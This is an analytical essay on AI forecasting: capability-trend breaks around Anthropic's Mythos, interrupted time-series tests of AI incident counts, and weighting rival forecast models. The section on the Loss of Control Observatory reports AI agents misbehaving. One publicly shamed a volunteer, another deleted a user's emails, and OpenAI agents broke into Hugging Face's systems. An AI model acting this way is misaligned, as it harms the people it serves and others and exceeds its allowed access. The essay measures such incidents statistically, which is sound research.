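Anthropic's graph shows Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos, two months later, at about 161. The old trend predicted a gain of about 2.6 points, so the remaining 5.4 points equal about four months of progress at the old rate. These scores are readings from a graph, and an error of one point in either would change the four-month estimate by nearly a month.

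One reason to think Mythos was a one-off jump is that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored on the old trend. Mythos also belonged to a new and reportedly larger class of AI models, and moving to a larger class could raise the capability level once without speeding up later progress. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, which also fits a one-off jump. However, nine days were too short for Mythos to have helped much with Opus 4.7, so that model's score is weak evidence about whether research would speed up later.

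Others doubted that there was much of a jump. Ramez Naam converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's public scale and found a smaller gain, though at least one older score on his graph doesn't match the published one. If METR's time horizons had doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, they would have reached nearly 14 hours by the time Mythos was announced. METR's estimate for Mythos, at least 16 hours, is close to that but is only a lower limit, so it doesn't show whether there was a jump. The newsletter Understanding AI had warned after Opus 4.6 that METR had too few hard tasks to tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

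### What the later models added

By November, the series was long enough for a better test. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI growth, to about 29 points a year according to the shortform post discussed below. That is almost exactly the slope Anthropic had estimated in April from the longer window, with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5. That estimate was far more accurate than the slope of 67.4 points a year, which would have taken the score from 161 to about 195 by October.

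METR's data included three AI models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that these models rule out a step at Mythos with no other change in growth, while granting that the public models alone could support one. Infobae reports that an earlier estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it added the unreleased models.

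Part of that increase may come from mixing public and unreleased models in the data. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased entries share dates with public models but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. If unreleased models appear mostly at the end of the series, that difference steepens the recent slope. This effect would add perhaps one or two points a year, enough to explain about half the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 but not the whole acceleration.

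dprkay also redrew the trend with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the data well. The fit is informal and leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. It does show that the best explanation may be a step and a bend together, in which case a regression with only a slope change counts some of Mythos's jump as lasting growth. A forecaster would expect about 25 points a year from the slope in this fit and about 29 from METR's.

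METR's own estimate depends on similar choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis methods. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes AI models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points, though METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

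The difference between a jump and a faster trend also mattered for safety policy, because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

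### One company or the whole frontier?

A speed-up at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that the frontier sped up a second time. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024) made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. On this reading, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its speed-up, and the frontier never reached four times its original pace. Anthropic's speed-up could then be the result of the same change to reasoning training, a year later.

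The scores in Epoch AI's table fit the first half of this account. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by about 15 points a year to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anthropic's rose by about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 14 points a year to Opus 4.5, so it had no comparable break in 2024. These rates are rough because each uses only a first and a last score.

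The public frontier doesn't show a second break either. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, almost the same as the slope Epoch AI found after April 2024. Two scores are too few to rule out a modest acceleration, and the public index leaves out unreleased models. The evidence for a second acceleration is fairly good for Anthropic but weak for the frontier as a whole.

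Future growth depends partly on what caused Anthropic's speed-up. If the cause was adopting reasoning training on a large scale, growth could settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If it was mainly AI assistance with research, as METR believes, better models could raise the rate again. Both explanations predict a similar bend in late 2025, so only a further speed-up would help tell them apart.

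### Does the choice of scale create the jump?

All these estimates assume that a point on the scale means the same amount of progress everywhere. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* rejects that assumption. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress removes differences in units, but the result still depends on the scale. In the earlier example, the horizon reaches four hours instead of the predicted two. On a logarithmic scale, that jump equals six months of progress. In raw hours it equals a year, because the trend's last predicted gain was one hour in six months and the jump adds two.

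Stretching or squeezing part of the scale can also remove a bend. If ECI points above 127 counted half as much, growth after April 2024 would be about 7.7 points a year instead of 15.5, slightly slower than before that date. The test results don't rule out such a scale, because the fitted index itself depends on assumptions about how ability translates into benchmark scores.

The best reply is that every company has to be measured on the same scale. Anthropic's best model also passed 127 in the first half of 2024, and its scores grew fairly steadily through that range. On the squeezed scale, OpenAI's acceleration would mostly shrink, but Anthropic would appear to slow to about 7 points a year while OpenAI, its main competitor, did not slow. No single rescaling can straighten two companies' trends if they bend at different scores. The order in which companies reach a given score, and the months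 between them, don't depend on the scale.

An artefact shared by all three measures is harder to rule out. The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index cover many of the same AI models and mostly use tasks that software can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. If companies train on such clear-cut tasks, all three measures can speed up together without a similar gain elsewhere, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. WeirdML V2 shows that scores on software-marked tasks don't always accelerate, but it is a single measure with a short history.

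Revenue is a possible check, since customers pay for more than benchmark scores. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have accelerated even if neither company's growth sped up. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

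## Do incident rates rise after capability jumps?

Forecasters often assume that more capable AI will cause more incidents. If they are right, incident counts should rise after a major release. A better AI model can change the total by changing how much people use AI or how much harm each use does. A regulator estimating how many reports it will have to handle needs to know the effect on the total. To judge whether AI is getting riskier, it needs to know the effect per use.

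### Projecting the old trend past a release

The usual test is an interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to the counts before the release, extends it past the release, and compares the later counts with the projection. The regression has the same step and bend as the one for capability scores, but with the logarithm of the expected count on the left:

ln μ = a + bt + L × S + c × max(0, t − τ)

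As before, S switches from 0 to 1 at τ, here the release date, and c is the change in slope. If the old trend predicted 20 incidents for the next month and the count immediately settles at 30, then e^L is 1.5.

The analyst fixes the date τ in advance instead of searching for the best-fitting date. The March 2022 changepoint in deepfake incidents is weaker evidence because Abraham and colleagues found the date first and then looked for tools released around that time.

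The gap between the counts and the projection measures the effect of the release only if the old trend would otherwise have continued. Other changes around the same time can produce a similar gap.

| Possible cause of a rise | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| More harm per use | Incidents grow faster than use |
| More users | Incidents grow in line with use |
| More attention | Reports of older events and of other companies' AI also rise |
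| A new kind of incident being counted | The rise disappears when that kind is left out |

Three checks help separate these causes. The first repeats the analysis at placebo dates, when nothing important was released. If the real date shows the largest rise out of 20 dates, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

The second check uses a comparison series that should respond to press interest in AI but not to the release itself. For a new chatbot, this could be incidents involving self-driving cars. If chatbot incidents double while self-driving incidents rise by half, there are 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 times as many chatbot incidents as the comparison would predict.

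The third check allows for the delay between release and wide use. If companies adopt a new AI model gradually over a year, the trend in incidents will bend some months after the release instead of jumping on release day. The analyst has to choose the delay in advance, ideally from usage data, because trying every delay from 0 to 12 months and keeping the one that fits best would be another search for a breakpoint.

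### ChatGPT and the OECD's records

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni, 2026) analysed 3,494 records from the OECD's monitor, dated January 2014 to October 2024. It compared the records before and after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported a 4.6-fold rise in monthly incidents.

The paper uses a plain average for each period. The 1,288 records before the release cover 107 months, an average of 12.0 a month, and the 2,206 after it cover 23 months, an average of 95.9. The second average is 8.0 times the first, not 4.6 times. However, the paper's yearly totals add up to 1,770 records by the end of 2021, more than the 1,288 it counts before the release. If the 2022 records were spread evenly over the year, the yearly totals imply about 22 records a month before the release and 50 after it, a 2.3-fold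 rise.

Incidents were rising long before ChatGPT, and none of these figures adjusts for that trend. An exponential fitted to the yearly totals for 2014 to 2022 grows by 42% a year. A series that grew at that rate throughout, with no change in November 2022, would still have an average over the last 23 months 4.7 times its average over the first 107 months.

The yearly totals are enough for a rough interrupted time series. Each projection in the table extends an exponential curve fitted to the previous three years. The rows before 2023 serve as placebo dates.

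| Year | Recorded | Projected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 134 | 159 | −16% |
| 2018 | 245 | 290 | −16% |
| 2019 | 349 | 467 | −25% |
| 2020 | 423 | 567 | −25% |
| 2021 | 512 | 563 | −9% |
| 2022 | 634 | 620 | +2% |
| 2023 | 892 | 774 | +15% |

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the count was 892, 15% above the projection. This was the largest upward difference of the seven, but any given year would rank first by chance one time in seven, and four of the six earlier counts were at least 15% below their projections. The 2023 count is also at the top of the 95% prediction interval, about 670 to 890, which would be wider if it allowed for overdispersion. An exponential fitted to all nine years projects 1,058 for 2023, which would put the count 16% below trend, but that curve fits worse, since it was already 110 too high for 2022. The paper also describes the 2019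 total as covering only six months, which affects the projections for 2020 to 2022.

The records for 2024 do not suggest a lasting rise either. The paper lists 198 through October, about 20 a month, compared with 74 a month in 2023. Raghupathi and colleagues call this a continued high rate, but it is slightly below the 2018 rate. The drop of nearly three quarters from 2023 seems more likely to be due to incomplete collection than to a real fall in incidents.

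The vocabulary of the records also changed, from terms such as "facial recognition" to "jailbreak" and "hallucination", so new kinds of incident were being recorded, but they account for a limited share of the increase. Depending on the method, between 237 and 375 records were mainly about ChatGPT and generative AI. Even if all of these came after the release, they would make up at most a fifth of the increase implied by the paper's monthly averages. Deepfakes were a separate, larger group, and newer image generators may also have made some of them possible.

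A total can also hide changes in opposite directions. Among the AIID entries that MIT has classified, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share blamed on a lack of capability or robustness fell. More capable AI may well help fraudsters while making fewer mistakes. But both figures are shares of a growing total, so the number of incidents blamed on these failings may still have risen.

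Raghupathi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show ChatGPT caused the increase, and they mention wider press coverage and general progress in AI as other possible causes. Their data are consistent with a modest rise in 2023 but are not good evidence of a several-fold jump.

### Scheming reports on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype of the Loss of Control Observatory and provides a better comparison series. The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X, dated 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. The abstract calls these transcripts, though many were just posts that might contain one.

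Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on how strong the evidence of scheming was. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that scheming explained better than an ordinary error did. In a test on 52 posts, the model's agreement with the consensus of two human reviewers was 0.77 on weighted kappa, compared with 0.70 between the reviewers. The team merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on the threshold.

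The team counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. They compared the daily counts with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every day in one period with every day in the other. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs (p = 5 × 10⁻¹²). The test assumes the days are independent, which they probably aren't, but a rise this large would still be statistically significant after correcting for this.

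Two comparison series grew much less. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A Poisson regression on all 152 days estimated growth of about 47% a month. When the team added the volume of both kinds of post as predictors, the estimate fell to about 27% a month. They also tried a negative binomial model because the counts were overdispersed. The trend was still significant, but its p-value was much larger, at 0.006.

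These comparisons make it unlikely that a general increase in complaints about AI explains the whole rise, but they cannot show whether AI caused more harm per use or was used more. If software developers, who posted most of the Observatory's cases, started giving much more of their work to AI agents, incidents could multiply while the general public complained only slightly more. A closer comparison would be with developers' posts about ordinary bugs in the same coding tools, because the number of those posts should also grow as developers use the tools more and post screenshots more often.

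Adjusting for post volume, like other corrections for attention, could also remove some of the real effect, because more incidents produce more posts about AI misbehaving. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable AI models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and a greater tendency for models to misbehave as possible causes, but do not claim to separate their effects.

### Were new AI models the cause?

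The paper notes that the rise coincided with a series of releases, but it doesn't test any particular date. It lists Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the agent framework OpenClaw in November, GPT-5.2-Codex in December, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models in February, and GPT-5.4 in March. Almost any date in this period is within a few weeks of a release, so there are hardly any placebo dates to compare.

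The totals suggest growth was uneven. Subtracting the first and last periods leaves 314 incidents in the 88 days between them. Steady exponential growth between the two periods would have produced about 415, so more of the rise came near the end than under steady growth. That would fit an effect of the February releases.

The rise would also fit a burst of attention. In mid-February, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code, the only incident to score 8. Another story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts. The team counted those posts as one incident, but merging duplicates cannot correct for users who read the story and then posted about separate cases of their own. The daily counts would allow a sharper test. If new AI models caused the rise, it should be concentrated in posts that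 name them and begin once people could use them, not when a story spread.

### After March 2026

The Observatory's later figures make steady growth look doubtful. The table combines the paper's counts with those in the unsigned blog post *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November – 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
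| 9 February – 12 March | 319 | 10.0 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

July's rate was about the same as February's and March's. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, there would have been roughly 1,850 in July. The Observatory may have changed its search terms or scoring since the prototype, so the periods may not be strictly comparable. But a sixfold difference is hard to attribute to small changes in method.

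The spring rate can only be estimated from the blog post's total of 1,664 incidents by August. If August was about as busy as July and the weeks before 9 February were typical of the winter, the rate from mid-March to the end of May was about six incidents a day. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the clearest candidate for a capability jump in that period, on 7 April. The rate apparently did not rise over the next two months, and it was lower in June than before the announcement. This is weak evidence against an effect, because announcing an AI model does not put it into wide use.

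A series can have two record months even after it has stopped growing steadily. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 8 September, reported that the latest two months had the most cases since monitoring began. June's count was too low to be one of the two, so they were presumably July and August, but the report gives no August figure.

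Greater attention to AI incidents could explain July's rise too. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests a few days later. If June's rate had continued until 20 July, reaching July's total would have required about 18 cases a day over the last 11 days, 3.5 times June's rate. An even spread of cases over July would rule out this explanation. Eastern Eye reports that a growing proportion of cases were severe, which is slight evidence against the explanation because extra attention would probably add mostly minor cases.

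### Capability as a predictor

None of the incident models described so far uses a measured capability score as a predictor. The simplest regression that includes capability would be

ln μ = ln E + a + bt + k × C

where E is the month's use of AI and C is the average ECI score of the AI models people were using, weighted by use. If ten more ECI points double the number of incidents per use, k is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069. Leaving out ln E would instead estimate the effect on the total, including incidents that occur because better AI attracts more users.

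This regression requires monthly incident counts dated by when the incidents happened, usage for the same products and countries, and each AI model's share of that usage. A measure of media attention would also help, but including it carries the same risk of removing part of the real effect. The frontier ECI score is easier to obtain than C, but it jumps on the day of a release, while C rises only as people switch to the new AI model.

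Even with perfect data, it would be hard to separate the effect of capability from that of time using a single series, because capability has risen in a nearly straight line. Suppose a database logs 40 incidents a month for two years, while C rises by 15.5 points a year and its monthly values are typically 1.5 points off a straight line. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of k is about 0.022, so an effect of 0.069, which means the incident rate doubles for every ten-point rise in C, would be 3.2 standard errors from zero. If the variance of the counts is four times their mean, roughly as it was for the AIID's quarterly totals, the same effect would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero and could easily be missed.

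Dropping the time trend bt makes the standard error about six times smaller, but k then absorbs the effect of everything else that grew over those two years, including reporting. Fitting only this version would probably show a strong and highly significant link between capability and incidents even if none existed.

A better design compares different AI models in the same month:

ln μₘₜ = ln Eₘₜ + aₜ + k × Cₘ

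The subscript m stands for the AI model and t for the month. Each month has its own level aₜ, which accounts for press interest and anything else that affects all AI models equally. The estimate of k then depends on whether more capable AI models had more incidents per use than weaker ones in the same month. The Observatory could probably supply the incident counts, since it already uses a scoring prompt to identify the AI model and company named in each post. The companies would have to supply the number of monthly sessions for each AI model.

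The comparison would still not be entirely fair, because people give the most capable AI models harder tasks and more access to their files and accounts. They are also more likely to post about a model that has just come out. Companies could reduce the first problem by reporting sessions by task type and level of access, so that analysts could compare only coding sessions in which the AI was allowed to delete files, for example.

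## How should a forecaster use several models that fit equally well?

Until companies publish such session counts, most forecasters will have several models with nearly equal scores. They can pick one model, combine them all with weights, or report each forecast separately.

### Ways to weight the candidates

Picking the model with the best score is reasonable if its lead is many standard errors, or if all the candidates give about the same forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster is giving one model all the weight because of a lead that could be due to chance.

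Akaike weights divide the total according to AIC. If Δᵢ is the number of points by which model i trails the best model, its weight is

wᵢ = e^(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ/2)

Under Akaike weighting, a model whose AIC is 2 points higher than the best model's gets 37% of the best model's weight, and one 10 points higher gets 0.7%. The formula treats the AIC values as accurate, which they are not in small samples.

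Bayesian model averaging starts from a prior probability P(Mᵢ) for each model, which is the forecaster's belief in it before seeing the data, and updates it:

P(Mᵢ | data) = P(data | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(data | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

The combined probability of an event is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by P(Mᵢ | data), the probability of each model given the data. This method assumes that exactly one candidate is true. The weights also depend on the parameter values each model allows, because P(data | Mᵢ) is an average over all of them. If an analyst lets the ceiling of a saturating curve range ten times as widely, and the curve fits well in only a small part of that range, P(data | Mᵢ) can fall by about nine tenths even though the best fit has not changed.

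Stacking chooses the weights that give the best combined forecast of left-out observations. It maximises

Σₜ ln(Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(yₜ))

where pᵢ(yₜ) is the probability that model i gives to observation t after fitting the others. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, recommended stacking because it does not assume that any candidate is true. They compared it with a simpler method that makes each weight proportional to e raised to the model's ELPD-LOO score.

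These methods can give very different results on the same data. The table shows their results for the linear and exponential curves fitted to the AIID totals of 98, 149 and 215. For 2030, the linear curve forecast 557 and the exponential curve forecast 2,237.

| Method | Weight on the exponential | Combined forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 1,400 |
| Akaike weights | 52% | 1,440 |
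| Weights from ELPD-LOO | 82% | 1,940 |
| Stacking | 100% | 2,240 |

Stacking gives the line no weight because the exponential predicted all three left-out counts better, so any weight on the line would lower the combined score. Three observations are weak grounds for dismissing the line. The other combined forecasts come out near 1,400, though neither curve predicts a count close to that. Reporting the curves' forecasts of 557 and 2,237 separately would tell a reader more, but a reader who needs a single probability would have to choose the weights.

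### Eight versions of one forecast

Abraham and colleagues compared eight versions of ARIMA on the monthly deepfake counts, and their AIC values ranged from 500.65 to 505.71. These values give the following weights.

| Version | e^(−Δ/2) | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 1.000 | 37.5% |
| ARIMA(2,1,1) | 0.405 | 15.2% |
| ARIMA(1,1,2) | 0.399 | 15.0% |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) | 0.268 | 10.1% |
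| ARIMA(2,1,2) | 0.208 | 7.8% |
| ARIMA(0,1,2) | 0.176 | 6.6% |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 0.130 | 4.9% |
| ARIMA(2,1,0) | 0.080 | 3.0% |

The best version, ARIMA(1,1,1), gets a weight of only about 0.38, partly because it shares the weight with models that are nearly the same. ARIMA(2,1,1), ARIMA(1,1,2) and ARIMA(2,1,2) all contain it as a special case, and their extra terms improve the log-likelihood by at most 0.42. The four probably give almost the same forecast and together hold 75% of the weight, so there is probably less doubt about the forecast than the 0.38 suggests.

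If the team had left out the three larger versions, ARIMA(1,1,1) would have had a weight of 60%. Adding these near-copies lowered its weight but raised the total weight on their shared forecast from 60% to 75%, without any new data. A forecaster can avoid this by dividing the weight among families of models first and then among the versions within each family. Stacking is less affected by copies, because a second model with the same predictions cannot improve the combined score.

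The weights also don't reflect the much larger disagreement between the forecasts from ARIMA (8.8 incidents a month), Prophet (16.4) and Gaussian process regression (2.6). All eight ARIMA versions level off, so their weighted average would probably be close to 8.8. Their weights already add up to 100%, so the other two models get no weight.

Adding ARIMA and Prophet to the table would be hard. ARIMA's likelihood here describes changes from month to month, while the others describe the counts themselves. Prophet also restrains its trend with a prior, so it isn't obvious how many free parameters to penalise. A backtest of all three on the same later months would be a fairer comparison.

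Abraham and colleagues instead took a plain average, 9.3 incidents a month, and gave no interval for it. Treating the three forecasts as a mixture with equal weights supplies one. If model i has a mean of mᵢ and a variance of σᵢ², and m is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The first term is the variance within the models' forecasts, here about 3.6, and the second is the variance between them, about 32. Differences between the models therefore account for roughly 90% of the total variance. The mixture's 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 20 incidents a month, whereas ARIMA's was 5 to 12.

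Weighting the models equally is also a judgement. The team wrote that the Gaussian process forecast has limited reliability over long periods, but it counts as much as the others in the average of 9.3. Without it, the average would be 12.6. They also cautioned against treating the two lower forecasts as independent support for a levelling off, since the models reach them for different reasons.

### When no candidate is true

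Bayesian model averaging becomes overconfident if every candidate is wrong. Suppose two growth curves are both wrong, but the log probability one gives each new observation is higher by 0.1 on average. After 100 observations, the odds in its favour are e^10, about 22,000 to 1, and the combined forecast comes almost entirely from that curve. Akaike weights have the same problem in long series. Stacking can give weight to both curves if each predicts some observations better than the other.

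Weights can also become extreme when the evidence is weak. Jonas Moss's four growth curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* differ by only about 6 points of ELPD-LOO, but weights proportional to e^ELPD would give the top curve about 400 times as much weight as the bottom one. Yao and colleagues also tested a version of this method that randomly reweights the observations many times and averages the weights, which makes such extreme results less likely.

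Stacking weights suit the kind of prediction they were scored on. Even a forecaster who took the weights from a six-month backtest would have to assume that they also suit a five-year forecast.

No method can give weight to a model that nobody has listed. Moss's four curves all depend only on the date. If growth depends on computing power instead, horizons should grow more slowly when companies expand their computing power more slowly. One model of this kind, based on OpenAI's projected computing power, predicts a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than simple extrapolation does. Moss's four curves could all miss such a delay, however a forecaster weighted them.

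### A curve that never reaches one month

A mixture for the date of a one-month time horizon has the formula

P(reached by date t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(reached by date t)

Moss's saturating curve almost never reaches that horizon, so giving it a weight of 20% limits the combined probability to about 80%, even if the other three curves all give probabilities near 100%. The table uses the crossing dates given earlier and treats the uncertainty around each as a bell curve. The weights are illustrative, not published estimates.

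| Weights: exponential, quadratic, power law, saturating | By start of 2028 | By start of 2029 | By start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, 27%, 27%, 20% | 29% | 74% | 80% |
| 60%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 11% | 69% | 80% |
| 15%, 40%, 40%, 5% | 43% | 91% | 95% |
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 50% | under 1% | 42% | 50% |

For 2028, the probability depends mostly on how the weight is split between the exponential and the two faster curves. By 2030, it depends almost entirely on the weight of the saturating curve. The capability data cannot determine these weights, so they come from the forecaster's priors, as Moss also notes.

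The mixture also has no useful average date, because some of its probability is on the threshold never being reached. The first row has a median of around June 2028, but its 90th percentile is "never". Averaging the dates from the three curves that reach the threshold would leave out the saturating curve.

New measurements can move the 80% limit. Suppose horizons reach 200 hours, an outcome that had a 20% chance under the saturating curve and was certain under the other three. By Bayes' rule, the saturating curve's weight falls from 20% to about 5%, and the limit rises to 95%. This works only if the forecaster has stated in advance how likely each ceiling is, because a forecaster who raises the ceiling after every new record can keep a 20% weight on saturation forever.

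### One shape parameter in the AI Futures model

One parameter in the AI Futures Project's model represents much of the same disagreement. The "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, measures how difficult each doubling of the time horizon is relative to the one before. If d is 1, every doubling requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in software. Each doubling is easier than the last if d is below 1 and harder if d is above 1.

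If effective compute grows at a steady rate, each doubling of the horizon also takes d times as long as the one before. When the first takes T months, the second takes dT, the third d²T, and so on. If d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of T / (1 − d) months. With T = 4 and d = 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

A horizon of one hour must double about 11 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If the first doubling takes four months, all 11 take 44 months when d is 1, but only 30 when d is 0.92. The full model produces larger differences because it also includes changes in computing power and the automation of AI research. With the default settings used soon after its release in December 2025, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. In a faster scenario built to reproduce a 2027 arrival,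 changing d from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034.

In a note on the limits of time horizons, a researcher at METR wrote that this parameter can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that an AI company would keep over its entire human software engineering staff if it had to give up one.

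The data are of little help in choosing between constant and accelerating exponential growth because the two give similar results over a short series. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.92 times as long as the one before (d = 0.92), four doublings from one hour to 16 hours take 14.2 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, growth would reach 11.7 hours by then. The results differ by less than 40%, well within the usual error of a factor of two. The difference would be clearer over a longer series, but a single change in the growth rate, like the one in 2024, could look much like a value of d below 1.

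### Should d be below 1?

The main reason to expect d below 1 is the earlier argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. But that argument would hold just as well if horizons doubled at a constant rate for another ten years and sped up only afterwards, so it does not support 0.92 or any other particular value of d today.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more specific reason why acceleration could begin at a lower level of general ability for software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such tasks, an AI can notice its mistakes, recover from them, and keep working until the result passes. By the same reasoning, acceleration should start later for work that is hard to check.

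One objection is that long tasks contain more steps as well as harder ones. If every step carries some chance of an error the AI cannot undo, its success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so its horizon stays finite however clever it becomes. Better reasoning could still make the horizon grow faster and faster until these errors became the main limit.

The objection weakens the argument from an infinite horizon, but a finite horizon may be long enough. With one fatal error per 10,000 hours of work, the 50% horizon would be about 6,900 hours, or three and a half working years. Whether d is below 1 before the horizon reaches that length depends on how quickly developers can reduce the error rate, and the objection does not settle that.

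The faster growth since 2024 is weak evidence for a lower d. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, leaned against that reading in December 2025. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where there was no reason to expect acceleration towards infinity, and he thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning explained the change at least as well. With his other settings unchanged, switching to a pure exponential delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. Much of the delay from choosing an exponential therefore depended on which past growth rate he extended.

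### What the forecasters changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

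The simplified calculation above suggests that Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time mattered more than his lower required horizon. Starting from one hour with d = 0.92, the shorter doubling time saves about 12 months, and the lower required horizon saves about two. At d = 1, the lower required horizon would save six months. The required horizon matters less when growth accelerates, because the last doublings take so little time.

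In a later update, the AI Futures Project added two methods that depend less on d. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which gets the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. The forecasters chose it partly because they disagreed so much about how strongly time horizons would accelerate.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other values mentioned in the update.

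| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

The required level matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years adds 28 months, assuming exponential growth with a four-month doubling time.

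The starting point has become the main uncertainty. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and Kokotajlo considers it roughly a lower bound. The estimate of the doubling time is also weak. It relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with one AI model and 4 with another seven months later. Part of that rise may come from the change in respondents and method, since the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

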